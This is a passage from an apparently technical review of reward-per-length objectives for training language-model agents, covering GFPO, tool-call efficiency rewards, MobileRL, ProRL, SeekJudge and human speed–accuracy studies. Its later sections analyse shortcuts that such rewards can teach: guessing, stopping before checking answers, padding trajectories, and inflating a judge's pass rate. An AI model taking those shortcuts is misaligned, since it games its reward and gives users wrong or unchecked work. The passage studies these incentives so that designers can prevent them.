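The savings also varied with difficulty. On the easiest quarter of the AIME 25 questions, the ratio filter removed 121.6% of the length that reinforcement learning had added, so responses ended up shorter than before training. It removed 79.1% on medium questions, 63.5% on hard ones and 56.5% on very hard ones. The difficulty-adaptive filter had the opposite pattern, removing 37.7% on easy questions and 60.3% on very hard ones.

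To find out what the shorter responses left out, the researchers used another language model to label each sentence by its purpose. Most of the reduction in length came from the parts that worked out and checked solutions, while the parts that restated the problem or gave the final answer hardly changed in length. In one geometry problem, the GRPO model calculated the area of the same triangle six times, while the model trained with the ratio filter calculated it once.

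### Which responses pass the filter

Rewards in this experiment ranged from −1 to 1, and negative rewards change which responses the filter keeps. Suppose five of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, and the other 11 are wrong and earn −1. The filter keeps all five correct responses because their ratios are positive. It fills the remaining three places with the longest wrong responses, whose ratios are closest to zero.

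An agent trained directly on R/L would learn from this ranking to make its failed responses longer. GFPO uses the ranking only to choose which responses to keep, then trains on their undivided rewards. The eight kept responses have a mean reward of 0.25, so each correct one gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29. The training loss weights every token in the batch equally, so the long wrong responses receive the largest total penalty because they have the most tokens. Keeping the shortest responses would have discarded most of the long wrong ones before the model could learn from them. Shrivastava and colleagues say this is why the ratio filter shortened responses more.

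The filter uses only the order of the responses, not the size of the ratios. If correct answers all earn about the same, the ratio filter keeps the shortest correct responses, then fills any remaining places with the longest wrong ones. A filter that subtracted a small penalty per token, which the experiment did not test, would also keep the shortest correct responses but would fill the remaining places with the shortest wrong ones. Dividing and subtracting would therefore differ here only in which wrong answers the model learns from.

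When eight or more responses were correct, the filter kept only correct ones. Their eight rewards still differed slightly, because the reward already contained a length term, which lowered the score of long correct answers, and a penalty for repeated phrases. If each response had earned exactly 1, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Instead, dividing by the rewards' standard deviation turned the small differences into full-sized advantages.

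Easy questions often produce groups like this, and the ratio filter saved the most on them. Those savings may depend on the length term in the reward as well as the filter. The length term alone wasn't enough, because the GRPO model was trained with the same reward and its responses still grew. Training with the filter and a plain reward for correctness would show whether the filter works alone.

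Savings may be smaller on hard questions because these produce few correct responses, which leaves the filter fewer short correct ones to choose. The researchers instead say that higher rewards on hard questions justify longer responses. That doesn't fit how the filter works, because it compares only responses to the same question, and a correct answer to a hard question earns no more than a correct answer to an easy one.

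Accuracy also fluctuated more during training with the ratio filter than with the others. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest this happens because the same passages appear in both long correct and long wrong responses, so the update pushes them in opposite directions. After training, the ratio-filtered model had the most consistent AIME 25 scores across 32 rounds of sampling. Those rounds all sampled from one trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if it were trained again.

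They tried stronger length penalties in early runs and report that these either barely shortened the responses or lowered accuracy. They give no figures for these runs, so we can't tell whether any of the penalties was about as strong as the filter.

### Correct answers per tool call

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, apply a similar idea to tools such as search engines. They measure "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls, but don't use this ratio itself in the training reward. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, describe that reward as comparing a run's number of tool calls with the fewest in any correct run from the same group.

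Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 and Qwen-Math language models with versions of both PPO and GRPO. They report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls and up to 215.4% higher tool productivity (correct answers per tool call), with comparable accuracy. These two figures describe nearly the same result. If accuracy doesn't change, making 68.3% fewer calls raises the number of correct answers per call by 215.5%.

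Ye and colleagues reimplemented the method on Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They tested it on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks can require many steps of searching the web, reading files and running code. The number of calls fell by 39% to 50%, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original models' accuracy.

The results were much worse on shorter questions, most of which require combining two facts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy and average number of calls on three tests of such questions, and the tool productivity calculated from those two figures.

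| Test | Before training | After training | Correct answers per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 66.0%, 3.09 calls | 52.0%, 1.51 calls | 0.21 → 0.34 |
| HotpotQA | 45.2%, 2.89 calls | 30.6%, 0.77 calls | 0.16 → 0.40 |
| MuSiQue | 21.4%, 6.22 calls | 15.6%, 1.11 calls | 0.03 → 0.14 |

On HotpotQA the model lost about a third of its correct answers, yet its tool productivity (correct answers per tool call) rose by about 150%. Judged by that ratio alone, it would have seemed the better model. The ratio should be reported with accuracy, because it can rise despite almost any loss of correct answers if the number of calls falls enough.

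Training also went wrong in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. After about 300 steps, it had nearly stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per run, so the researchers had to test an earlier version. The two smaller models did not collapse in this way. It is hard to say how common the problem is, because there is only one reported run at that size and it used a reimplementation instead of the original code.

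### A fall in tool calls that nobody rewarded

Ye and colleagues compare their trained models with models that had no such training, but not with a model trained by reinforcement learning on correctness alone. Their results therefore don't show how much of the effect came from the efficiency reward and how much from the rest of the training.

That effect can be large. *OpenThinkIMG* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts, using tools that zoom in, read text and draw guide lines. The model's tool calls fell from about 0.63 per question at the start of reinforcement learning to between 0.10 and 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps, a drop of more than 80%. Its accuracy rose from 45.7% before reinforcement learning to 59.4% after it.

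The reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no penalty for calling a tool. (One sentence in the paper says the step rewards also depend on tool outputs, but the reward formula includes only the answer.) The model's responses grew from about 66 tokens to between 83 and 86 over the same period, so it wasn't simply learning to do less of everything.

Su and colleagues interpret the fall in tool use as a sign that the model learned to call tools only when they help. It could also have learned that its own calls often went wrong, or that it could answer most of the questions without tools. Earlier training may explain part of the fall. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained on 2,942 worked examples, half of which used tools, so the initial rate of 0.63 may reflect that mixture more than a need for tools.

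The experiment's training loss also divides each run's contribution by its number of actions. Like GRPO's division by tokens, this gives each action more weight in correct runs with few actions. The fall in tool calls may come from that division, from the reward for correct answers, or from both.

Ordinary training doesn't always reduce tool use. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* examined a run in which it rose slightly. Because tool use can rise or fall, each study needs its own comparison model, trained the same way but without the efficiency reward.

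### Reward per step on a phone

The most direct use of the ratio comes from agents that operate Android apps by tapping, swiping and typing. In *MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an attempt earns r = 1 if it completes the task and r = 0 if it fails. The researchers then multiply r by a factor that depends on the number of steps, T:

r × (1 − α(T − T_min)/T).

T_min is the number of steps in the shortest successful attempt at the same task, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 1, the value in their list of settings, the expression in brackets simplifies to T_min/T, so the reward is r × T_min/T. This is the reward per step multiplied by the length of the shortest successful attempt.

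Multiplying by T_min puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale. With plain reward per step, a perfect attempt at a 5-step task scores 0.2 and a perfect attempt at a 40-step task scores 0.025. With the adjustment, both score 1. In either task, taking twice as many steps as necessary halves the score.

In this experiment, though, GRPO cancels the factor T_min. Because it divides by the standard deviation, multiplying every reward in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. They are therefore the same as if the researchers had trained on r/T. A group of four attempts at one task shows this:

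| Attempt | Reward per step | Adjusted reward | Advantage from either | Advantage from r alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 10 steps | 0.1 | 1 | +1.52 | +0.58 |
| Success in 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.5 | +0.17 | +0.58 |
| Success in 40 steps | 0.025 | 0.25 | −0.51 | +0.58 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | −1.18 | −1.73 |

Xu and colleagues point out that failures still score 0, so an agent can't raise its reward by giving up early. But the 40-step success now has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. That is harmless if the agent can reliably find the 10-step route, but if the 10-step success was lucky, training discourages a slower method that may work more often.

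They justify the adjustment by saying that long successes would otherwise contribute more terms to the update. But the loss printed in the paper already divides each attempt's contribution by its number of steps, so long and short successes have equal total weight. Each step of a short success therefore already counts for more, and the adjustment adds a further preference for short successes.

The researchers tested each part of their method on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on demonstrations. Besides the length adjustment, the method replays successful attempts at difficult tasks.

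| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 56.8% |
| Full method | 71.1% |
| Without the length adjustment | 69.1% |
| Without replay | 63.6% |
| Without the length adjustment or replay | 58.5% |

The adjustment raised the score by 2 percentage points with replay and about 5 without it. Two points is between two and three tasks on this test, so the smaller gain could be chance, although the scores are averages over three runs. The adjustment had a clearer effect on length. The agent trained with it usually took fewer steps than the one trained without it, at every level of task complexity and whether or not the agents succeeded.

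The two agents differ only in the adjustment, so this experiment provides better evidence for reward per step than the studies of tool calls do. Adding a preference for short successes saved steps without reducing the success rate. But the experiment doesn't establish that division was the best way to add that preference, because no agent was trained with a plain penalty per step.

A fair comparison would also have to define when a fixed penalty is as strong as the ratio. If the shortest success takes 10 steps, one extra step under the ratio lowers the reward by about 0.1 when an attempt is near 10 steps long, but by only about 0.025 when it is near 20. A fixed penalty that matches the ratio at one length will therefore be too strong or too weak at others. One solution would be to adjust the penalty until both agents take the same average number of steps, then compare how many tasks they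 complete.

### Success weighted by path length

MobileRL's reward closely resembles success weighted by path length (SPL), a standard score for robots and simulated agents that navigate buildings. A successful episode scores ℓ/max(p, ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest route to the goal and p is the length of the agent's route. A failed episode scores 0, and SPL is the average over all episodes. An agent that walks 20 metres to a goal when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5.

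If we measure both lengths in steps and the agent's shortest success is the shortest possible route, the two formulas give the same score. They differ when the agent hasn't found the best route. Suppose a task needs 10 steps but every successful attempt takes 20. SPL gives each attempt 0.5, because its shortest length, ℓ, comes from a map of the building. MobileRL gives each one a full score of 1, because it compares them with the agent's own shortest success so far.

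This makes SPL the better measure of progress, since a score of 0.5 means the same thing throughout training. The map makes this possible, but most tasks for language models have nothing like it. Nobody can look up the smallest number of searches needed to answer a question, so designers have to estimate a reference length another way.

### Where the reference length comes from

Using the agent's best attempt as the reference takes little compute, but the reference shrinks as the agent's attempts get shorter. If the reference is a number of tool calls, one correct answer without any calls reduces it to zero, even if the model guessed. Ye and colleagues consider this moving reference a weakness of the reward from *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, and their own method sets a reference for each task before training begins.

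They start with a recorded run that completed the task. A language model reduces it to the essential steps and lists the evidence that each step should find, and a second check looks for mistakes. The number of essential steps becomes the task's budget, B. During training, a run that makes S calls has the cost

u = S/B + the share of the required evidence that it didn't find,

with repeated calls counted twice. A correct run earns 1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u)). The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so the reward always stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ sets how steeply it falls as the cost rises.

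With a budget of four calls and γ set to 1, a correct run that finds all the evidence earns 1 if it uses four calls, about 1.23 if it uses two, and 0.62 if it uses eight. A correct answer with no calls and no evidence is scored like the four-call run and also earns 1, so a lucky guess gains nothing by skipping calls. A run with a wrong answer can earn partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than any correct run.

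The model also learns to respond to a tag in the prompt that asks for low or high effort. Training penalizes each call more heavily when the tag is low. The table gives accuracy on GAIA and the average number of calls.

| Model | Before training | Fewest calls in the group as reference | Fixed budget, low effort | Fixed budget, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
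| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

With the fixed budget, the number of calls stayed well above zero throughout training for all three model sizes. In the 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of the reduction in calls at low effort came from runs that had previously used all 20 permitted calls. Nearly all of those runs had ended in a wrong answer, so much of the reduction came from failing sooner, which does not lower accuracy. But the model also used 57.5% fewer calls on questions it answered correctly every time both before and after training.

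The fixed budget didn't solve the problem with short questions. On 2Wiki, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort. With the moving-reference reward, accuracy was 70.6%. The choice of training tasks may be partly responsible, since the researchers used only tasks whose recorded runs had at least five calls. A model that learns to cut calls on those tasks may cut too many when a question needs only two or three.

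We also can't attribute the better GAIA results to the fixed budget alone, because the method changes the reference, penalizes missing evidence and adds the recorded successful run to every training group. Removing the penalty for missing evidence barely changed the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy but raised its average number of calls from 3.42 to 4.00, with almost all of the increase on questions it got wrong. The researchers didn't test the same method with a moving reference.

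A reference length can also cover a whole batch of questions. *CARE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a training method for models that reason about videos, divides the length of a response mainly by the average length of correct responses in the batch. Easy and hard questions then share a reference, so a sensible answer to a hard question can look wasteful. The method rewards longer reasoning while the model is weak and shorter reasoning once it is strong. It also adjusts for difficulty, but in the later stages the printed formula penalises length more heavily on questions the model often gets wrong, which is probably the opposite of what most designers would want.

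Other methods adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the task, so they don't need a reference length. *AdaTIR* (2026) penalises tool calls more on tasks that the model usually gets right, and applies the penalty only to correct runs. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also adjusts its penalty to difficulty. It saved fewer calls in 3-billion-parameter models than in 7-billion-parameter models, apparently because the smaller models made fewer unnecessary calls to begin with.

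Ye and colleagues argue against subtracting a penalty for each call because a failed run with few calls could then score higher than a successful run with many. This happens only if the penalty is large. With a limit of 20 calls, a success worth 1 and a failure worth 0, every success still scores higher than every failure if the penalty is below 0.05 per call. They could have tested such a penalty to show how much their more complicated reward gains over simple subtraction.

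## When is a short, high-reward trajectory the right thing to learn?

A designer who divides reward by activity accepts a lower reward on one task so that the agent can finish it sooner. This is a good trade when five conditions hold:

- The task repeats.
- Someone can spend the saved activity on work of similar value.
- L includes every cost of an episode.
- R includes everything that matters, including errors that people find later.
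- The tasks are comparable, or the designer normalises each one separately.

### Using the saved activity

*Learning to maximize reward rate* explains the first two conditions with the example of buying a coat. A shopper who pays more for a better coat has less money for everything else, so the best plan is to get the most value per unit of money. The argument fails if the shopper needs nothing else, or if the money is a voucher for that one shop.

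An agent gains nothing by hurrying through a task that happens only once, but many working systems fall between a single attempt and an endless supply of tasks. Suppose a company's model answers 10,000 customer questions a day. If its answers become half as long, customers don't send more questions, but the company pays for fewer tokens. Each saved token is worth its market price, however well the model performs, so the objective E[R] − λE[L], with λ set to that price, suits this case better than a ratio. The ratio of means implicitly penalizes each token more as the model improves, even though the company pays no more for it.

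A designer can check whether the system uses the activity saved by shorter answers by capping answer length for a day and counting completed tasks. The system is using the saved activity if the count rises, but not if only idle time rises.

The agent must also be able to use the saved steps on work of similar value. In the earlier choice between 6 units of reward in 4 steps and 10 units in 10 steps, the first option has the higher ratio. But if the only other tasks available yield 0.2 units per step, the six saved steps add just 1.2 units, which doesn't make up for the 4 units lost. The designer should therefore estimate how much reward an extra step would yield on the tasks in the queue, and subtract that amount from the reward for each step used.

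### Speed and accuracy in people

In experiments on quick decisions, most of the five conditions hold by design. A volunteer makes hundreds of similar judgements, every correct answer is worth the same, and the experimenter controls the delays. Taylor and colleagues calculate the reward rate as

accuracy / (mean response time + fixed delays + error rate × extra delay after an error).

In their first experiment, the fixed delays came to one second, and an error added another.

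The highest reward rate comes with some errors because each extra moment of watching helps less than the one before. Suppose that a person who watches for t seconds makes an error with probability 0.5e^(−2t). With the delays above, the formula gives these rates:

| Time watching | Correct | Correct answers per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.56 s | 84% | 0.49 |
| 1 s | 93% | 0.45 |
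| 2 s | 99% | 0.33 |

A person who waits two seconds before answering is nearly always right, but earns no more per second than one who guesses at once. Reward per second is highest at 0.56 seconds, when one answer in six is wrong. *A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making* describes the same pattern as an inverted U, in which reward rate rises and then falls as the person demands more evidence.

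The example also shows why L has to include all the time and other resources an episode uses. If the formula left out the one-second fixed delay, the best time would appear to be 0.29 seconds, with 72% of answers correct. A person who used that time in the real task would earn about 6% less than the maximum. A larger omission causes a larger loss, as in the earlier setup calculation. To check for omissions, a designer can add up L over a month of episodes and compare the total with the full bill for running the system. A large gap means L leaves something out, such as starting the software or having a person review the results.

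It is less clear whether people reach the best reward rate. *Of monkeys and men* reviews experiments by Bogacz, Balci, Simen and their colleagues, in which volunteers gathered about as much evidence before deciding as the highest reward rate requires. Some volunteers, at least before they knew the task well, waited longer and gave up reward rate for accuracy. The review suggests that people may care about a mixture of reward rate and accuracy. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) also reports near-optimal reward rates in decisions that combine evidence from several senses.

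Taylor and colleagues recruited 133 students and used data from 101 of them to compare the 60-second and 40-judgement blocks. They told half the groups to earn as many points per minute as possible.

| Block | Instructions | Mean response time | Correct | Correct answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 judgements | No stated goal | 0.76 s | 79.4% | 0.404 |
| 60 seconds | No stated goal | 0.88 s | 72.0% | 0.333 |
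| 40 judgements | Points per minute | 0.78 s | 78.8% | 0.396 |
| 60 seconds | Points per minute | 0.82 s | 77.4% | 0.379 |

The groups with timed blocks earned less per second, but they were both slower and less accurate, so they may have seen the motion less clearly rather than chosen a worse strategy. To separate strategy from ability, the researchers estimated how well each person could judge the motion, simulated different levels of caution for a person of that ability, and compared the level that earned the most per second with the person's actual level. They concluded that people come at least as close to the best reward rate with a fixed number of judgements as with a fixed time.

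The students with 40-judgement blocks probably had a use for the time they saved, even though it earned them no extra points. They were working online for course credit and could finish early by answering quickly.

The researchers excluded 31 students who scored below 60%. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also remove some who were following the best strategy. Under the formula, someone who answers at random after 0.3 seconds gets 0.28 correct answers per second. Someone who needs a full second to get 60% right gets only 0.25, so that person would do better by guessing.

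### Errors that people find later

The extra delay after an error acts like time spent repairing it. If it were five seconds instead of one in the example above, the best time would rise from 0.56 to about 1 second, and accuracy from 84% to 93%. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment by Evans and colleagues which suggested that people's usual caution is about right when errors cause longer delays. This may be because people are used to mistakes that take a while to fix.

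An agent learns to be this careful only if errors reduce its reward or add to its measured activity. Suppose a programming agent earns 1 when its change passes the tests, but one change in ten contains a fault that an engineer discovers a week later. The agent has already received full reward for the faulty change, and taking longer to avoid such faults lowers its ratio. The designer can subtract a penalty for expected repairs from R or add the repair time to L, but first has to find out how common these faults are.

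Scoring the same runs with a second measure that isn't used in training can help reveal drawbacks that the reward leaves out. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SeekJudge*, where they trained agents to operate desktop software. A language model judged each run to set the reward, and the researchers also scored every run with the benchmark's fixed rules. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate according to their own judge rose by 13.7 percentage points, and the fixed rules confirmed 9.5 of those points. With an older judge, CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points, but the rules confirmed only 5.1.

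The fixed rules make mistakes too. In a separate set of 71 runs where the rules disagreed with a strong model, a person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the model 48 times. The designer can therefore use a gap between two measures to choose which runs to examine, but not to decide which measure is right. For a ratio objective, it would help to compare the gap for short and long runs. If the second measure rejects many more of the short ones, the agent is probably skipping steps that it should have been rewarded for taking.

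### Easy and hard tasks

A single reward rate for all tasks can lead an agent to abandon the hard ones, as in the earlier mix of easy and hard questions. A person would also get the highest reward rate by answering faster when the evidence is poor, because extra time then adds little accuracy. According to Taylor and colleagues, Balci and others found that people instead became too cautious as tasks got harder. This caution lowers their reward rate, but most people who ask for help with a hard problem would prefer it to a quick guess.

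Normalising each task separately removes the incentive to skip. MobileRL does this with the length of the shortest success. RLOO-LP, a training method by Arora and Zanette, instead uses the typical length of correct responses to the same question. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give its reward for a correct response as

1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation),

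where the mean and standard deviation come from correct responses to that question. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the mean, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Wrong responses score 0. With α = 0.5, a correct response of average length earns 0.75, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.63. These figures are the same whether the average is 1,000 tokens or 10,000.

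To check this condition, a designer should compare success rates at each level of difficulty before and after training, because gains on easy tasks can hide losses on hard ones. Normalising also makes the agent spend time on hard tasks that earn little per step, so it completes fewer tasks overall. The designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### When total reward pays for padding

Without a correction for length, an agent can learn to add steps because most steps earn some reward. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a recommender system designed to interest people in something new. To lead a science-fiction fan to a comedy, for example, the system recommends a path of up to ten films that gradually become more comic. Its reward combines the average chance that the user accepts each film on the path, the increase in the user's interest in the target, and the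 rise in the target's rank among all films. A model trained on past behaviour estimates all three.

Under ordinary policy gradient training, paths grew to the maximum length of ten within a few hundred updates, and nearly all users received the same path. This happened with each of the three rewards when it was used alone.

Hou and colleagues explain it by splitting the reward for a path into the change that each item makes. On average, these changes were positive. In their simplified model, the system stops after each item with probability p, and the item at position t adds μₜ on average. The expected total is then

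μ₁ + μ₂(1 − p) + μ₃(1 − p)² + …

If every μ is positive, lowering p raises every term after the first, so training pushes p towards zero. Hou and colleagues accept that the best paths may be long, but they worry that adding items is much easier to learn than choosing good ones, so the system learns to lengthen paths first and then stops exploring.

The acceptance reward is already divided by length, since it is an average over the items in the path, but paths still grew to ten items when it was the only reward used in training. Later items apparently scored above the average of the items before them, perhaps because a user who has accepted several similar films seems likely to accept another.

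ProRL addresses this by subtracting the mean step reward from the reward for every step. It estimates this mean during the first pass through the training data and then keeps it fixed. An average step therefore earns zero, so adding average steps to a path doesn't increase its total reward.

Subtracting the mean from each of L steps gives R − λL, which penalises every step by λ, the total reward of the early paths divided by their total length. This λ is the early system's reward rate, as in the first round of Dinkelbach's method. Dinkelbach's method would then raise λ as the system improved, but ProRL doesn't. Once the system chooses better items, its average step earns more than λ, and longer paths start to increase R − λL again. This may partly explain why average path length on film data rose from 1.6 items after the first pass to 3.8 after the tenth.

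Hou and colleagues tested the full method with and without this step, which they call reward centring, on data about films, video games and books.

| Data | Reward centring | Items accepted | Gain in interest | Gain in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | No | 97% | 1.24 | 650 |
| Films | Yes | 85% | 2.85 | 728 |
| Games | No | 94% | 0.32 | 198 |
| Games | Yes | 56% | 1.12 | 340 |
| Books | No | 84% | 1.88 | 1,002 |
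| Books | Yes | 86% | 2.98 | 1,383 |

Centring moved users closer to the target on all three datasets, but on games it also lowered the predicted acceptance of the items along the way from 94% to 56%. Hou and colleagues argue that the uncentred version favoured easy clicks too much. Their argument is reasonable if reaching the target is the main goal, though a user who dislikes almost half of the recommendations might leave before the end. The same step also divides each reward by its standard deviation, so the results may partly reflect a different balance among the three rewards, as well as the changed incentive for length.

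Centring alone didn't control length. In another comparison on the film data, every method used the same centred rewards and differed only in how it calculated the advantage. With one baseline for the whole path, as in GRPO, paths averaged 10 items throughout. With no baseline, they shrank to 1.5. The full ProRL method, which gives each position in the path its own baseline and counts only the rewards still to come, settled at 3.8. Hou and colleagues attribute ProRL's stability to less noisy updates, but noise alone doesn't explain why one of the other methods produced the longest possible paths and another produced very short ones.

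They also tried subtracting an amount chosen by hand, using only the interest reward on the book data. Small amounts left paths at ten items, 0.6 standard deviations of the step reward made their length unstable, 0.8 reduced them to about one item, and 1.0 made them almost empty.

Such abrupt changes occur when every step earns about the same reward μ, because the objective is then L × (μ − λ), where L is the trajectory length and λ is the fixed penalty per step. The best length is the maximum when λ is below μ and the minimum when λ is above it. A fixed penalty reliably produces a moderate length only when later steps earn less than earlier ones. On tasks like this, it is safer to estimate the mean reward per step from data than to guess a penalty.

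SeekJudge averages step scores to avoid rewarding padding. Its judge gives each run an overall score and puts each step into one of nine classes, worth between −0.15 and +0.15. A step that completes part of the task earns 0.15, and a routine step earns 0. The reward is the overall score plus twice the mean step score. Wan and colleagues chose the mean over the sum so that a longer run would earn nothing extra for its additional steps.

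Suppose three steps in a run each complete part of the task and the rest are routine. The mean step score adds 0.18 to the reward if the run has 5 steps, but only 0.06 if it has 15. A sum would add the same amount to both, but it would also reward an agent for finding more ways to earn small positive scores.

Averaging also dilutes mistakes. If a run contains one harmful action worth −0.15 and its other steps are routine, the deduction is 0.06 over 5 steps but only 0.02 over 15. The judge limits this by giving −0.05 to pointless repetition and to steps outside the correct workflow, so an agent would have to make its padding look useful.

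Wan and colleagues tested the step scores on a 7-billion-parameter agent that edits presentations. Adding the mean step score raised success on new tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a 5-point difference between two runs is encouraging but not decisive. In a second test, they also gave each step credit for its own score. Success changed by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across six settings, with no consistent gain. Neither test compared the mean with a sum, so the case for averaging rests on the argument about padding rather than a measured result.

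### The most accurate length and the most efficient one

Even a designer who cares only about accuracy may want shorter responses. Nohara and colleagues trained three small language models with length penalties of different strengths, then compared their average response length with their accuracy. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers trained all three on mathematics, and the first on writing code as well.

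The comparison covers two losses without a length penalty (GRPO's original loss and the token mean) and three methods that favour short responses (RLOO-LP, Adaptive Length Penalty and DRPO). Adaptive Length Penalty subtracts an amount from the reward for each token, and subtracts more on questions that the model usually gets right. DRPO gives shorter correct responses more weight in training but never pushes the model away from a correct response because of its length.

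In most settings, accuracy rose with response length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. In one comparison, it peaked at 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens and was 19.5% with more than 12,000. Methods without a length penalty tended to produce responses longer than the most accurate length. For the DeepSeek model, the pattern remained when the researchers gave every method the same training time. It also remained when they doubled the permitted response length during testing, so the length limit alone doesn't explain why long responses were less accurate.

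Nohara and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers to each problem and looked at the most common one to find out why very long and very short responses fail. With very long responses, the most common answer was correct as often as before or more often, but the model gave other answers more frequently. Suppose 7 of 10 answers to a problem are correct at a moderate length, but only 5 of 10 at a greater length, with the other five all different. The most common answer is correct in both cases, but accuracy drops from 70% to 50%. With very short responses, the most common answer was often wrong. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the model stopped reasoning too early.

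The best length therefore also depends on how people use the answers. A system that samples many responses and takes the most common one can benefit from longer reasoning than a system that gives a single response, although every sample takes compute.

The length at which accuracy peaks depends on the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the model. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, accuracy rose with length over the whole range for two models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. An earlier version of the paper also tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not yet learned to reason at length. Its accuracy also rose with length, and consistently fell under stronger length penalties. Nohara and colleagues suggest that such a model has to write long attempts to learn how to reason. If so, a designer should add a length penalty only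 after the model has learned.

They also tried the simplest filter from Shrivastava and colleagues, which keeps the shortest 8 of 16 responses, but couldn't reproduce the reduction in length. Responses grew longer than with no filter. They suspect this happened because the filter removed long wrong responses from training. If so, the reward-per-token filter might have worked better, but they didn't test it.

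The length with the best accuracy per token is usually shorter still. At the 6,600-token peak, the model gets about 3.7 correct answers per 100,000 tokens. Halving the length of its responses would raise its accuracy per token as long as it still answered more than 12.4% of the questions correctly. At 15%, for example, it would be more efficient by this measure, but it would have lost about two fifths of its correct answers.

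On AIME 2025, the version of Qwen3-4B-Base with the longest responses was about 1.6 times as accurate as the version with the shortest. If the longest responses used more than about 1.6 times as many tokens, the version with the shortest responses had higher accuracy per token despite being less accurate.

Shortening responses from 12,000 tokens to 6,600 therefore makes sense even for a question that someone asks only once, because it raises both accuracy and accuracy per token. Shortening them further lowers accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if the five conditions hold.

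## Which shortcuts does a ratio reward, and what prevents them?

An agent can raise its reward per unit of activity by skipping work that the reward doesn't check, or by doing that work where L doesn't count it. Some of these shortcuts follow from the ratio itself. Others come from how training programs rescale rewards, and these also affect agents trained with an ordinary length penalty.

### Guessing

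If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a 10-token guess that is right 5% of the time averages 0.005 per token, while a 2,000-token solution that is right 90% of the time averages 0.00045. A model that maximises reward per token should therefore guess, even though it will be wrong 95% of the time.

A small setup cost s removes the advantage. The two strategies earn the same when

0.05 / (10 + s) = 0.9 / (2,000 + s),

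which gives s ≈ 107 tokens. If L also includes a prompt longer than that, the solution has the higher ratio.

A designer can also subtract a penalty c for each wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability q then loses reward on average if c exceeds q/(1 − q), which is about 0.05 here and one third for a question with four options. This works better with the ratio of means than with the mean of ratios, which divides each penalty by the length of its own trajectory and so teaches the model to take longer when it fails.

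Another remedy is to limit how much reward a long answer can lose. Under plain division, a correct 2,000-token answer earns 99.5% less than a correct 10-token one. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) caps the loss for a correct answer at a fraction α of its reward. At α = 0.4, the highest value tested, the 2,000-token solution earns at least 0.54 on average and the 10-token guess at most 0.05. The guess could earn more than the solution only if α were above 0.94.

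Mild discounting has a similar effect. The designer multiplies the final reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every token. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible success rate and the shortest average length among policies with that rate. In the guessing example, γ must be above about 0.9986. At γ = 0.9999, the solution scores 0.74 and the guess 0.05. The paper reports much shorter responses on school and competition mathematics with unchanged accuracy, although accuracy began to fall once responses dropped below a certain length.

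In the tool-use experiments, the closest case to guessing was a model that cut its searches on HotpotQA and lost a third of its correct answers. In theory, a ratio could teach a model to answer everything in a few tokens, but the reward-per-token filter of Shrivastava and colleagues didn't produce such a model. Training may rarely get that far, because a policy gradient method reinforces only the responses that the model samples. A model that starts with long solutions has to reach short guesses through a series of shorter solutions, each with a higher ratio than the last.

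### Stopping before the check

Suppose a model reaches an answer after 1,000 tokens and is right 85% of the time. A perfect check would raise its accuracy to 100%, a relative gain of about 18%. If the denominator includes no setup tokens, a check longer than about 176 tokens lowers the ratio even though it catches every mistake. With 1,000 setup tokens in the denominator, the check could take up to about 353 tokens without lowering the ratio.

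Discounting also discourages checks, because a check that finds no fault leaves the surroundings unchanged but delays every later reward by one turn. *ProCredit* (2026), which studies agents that act over many turns, calls the effect of such turns a length tax. In the paper's experiments, discounting shortened the agents' runs on easy, medium and hard tasks.

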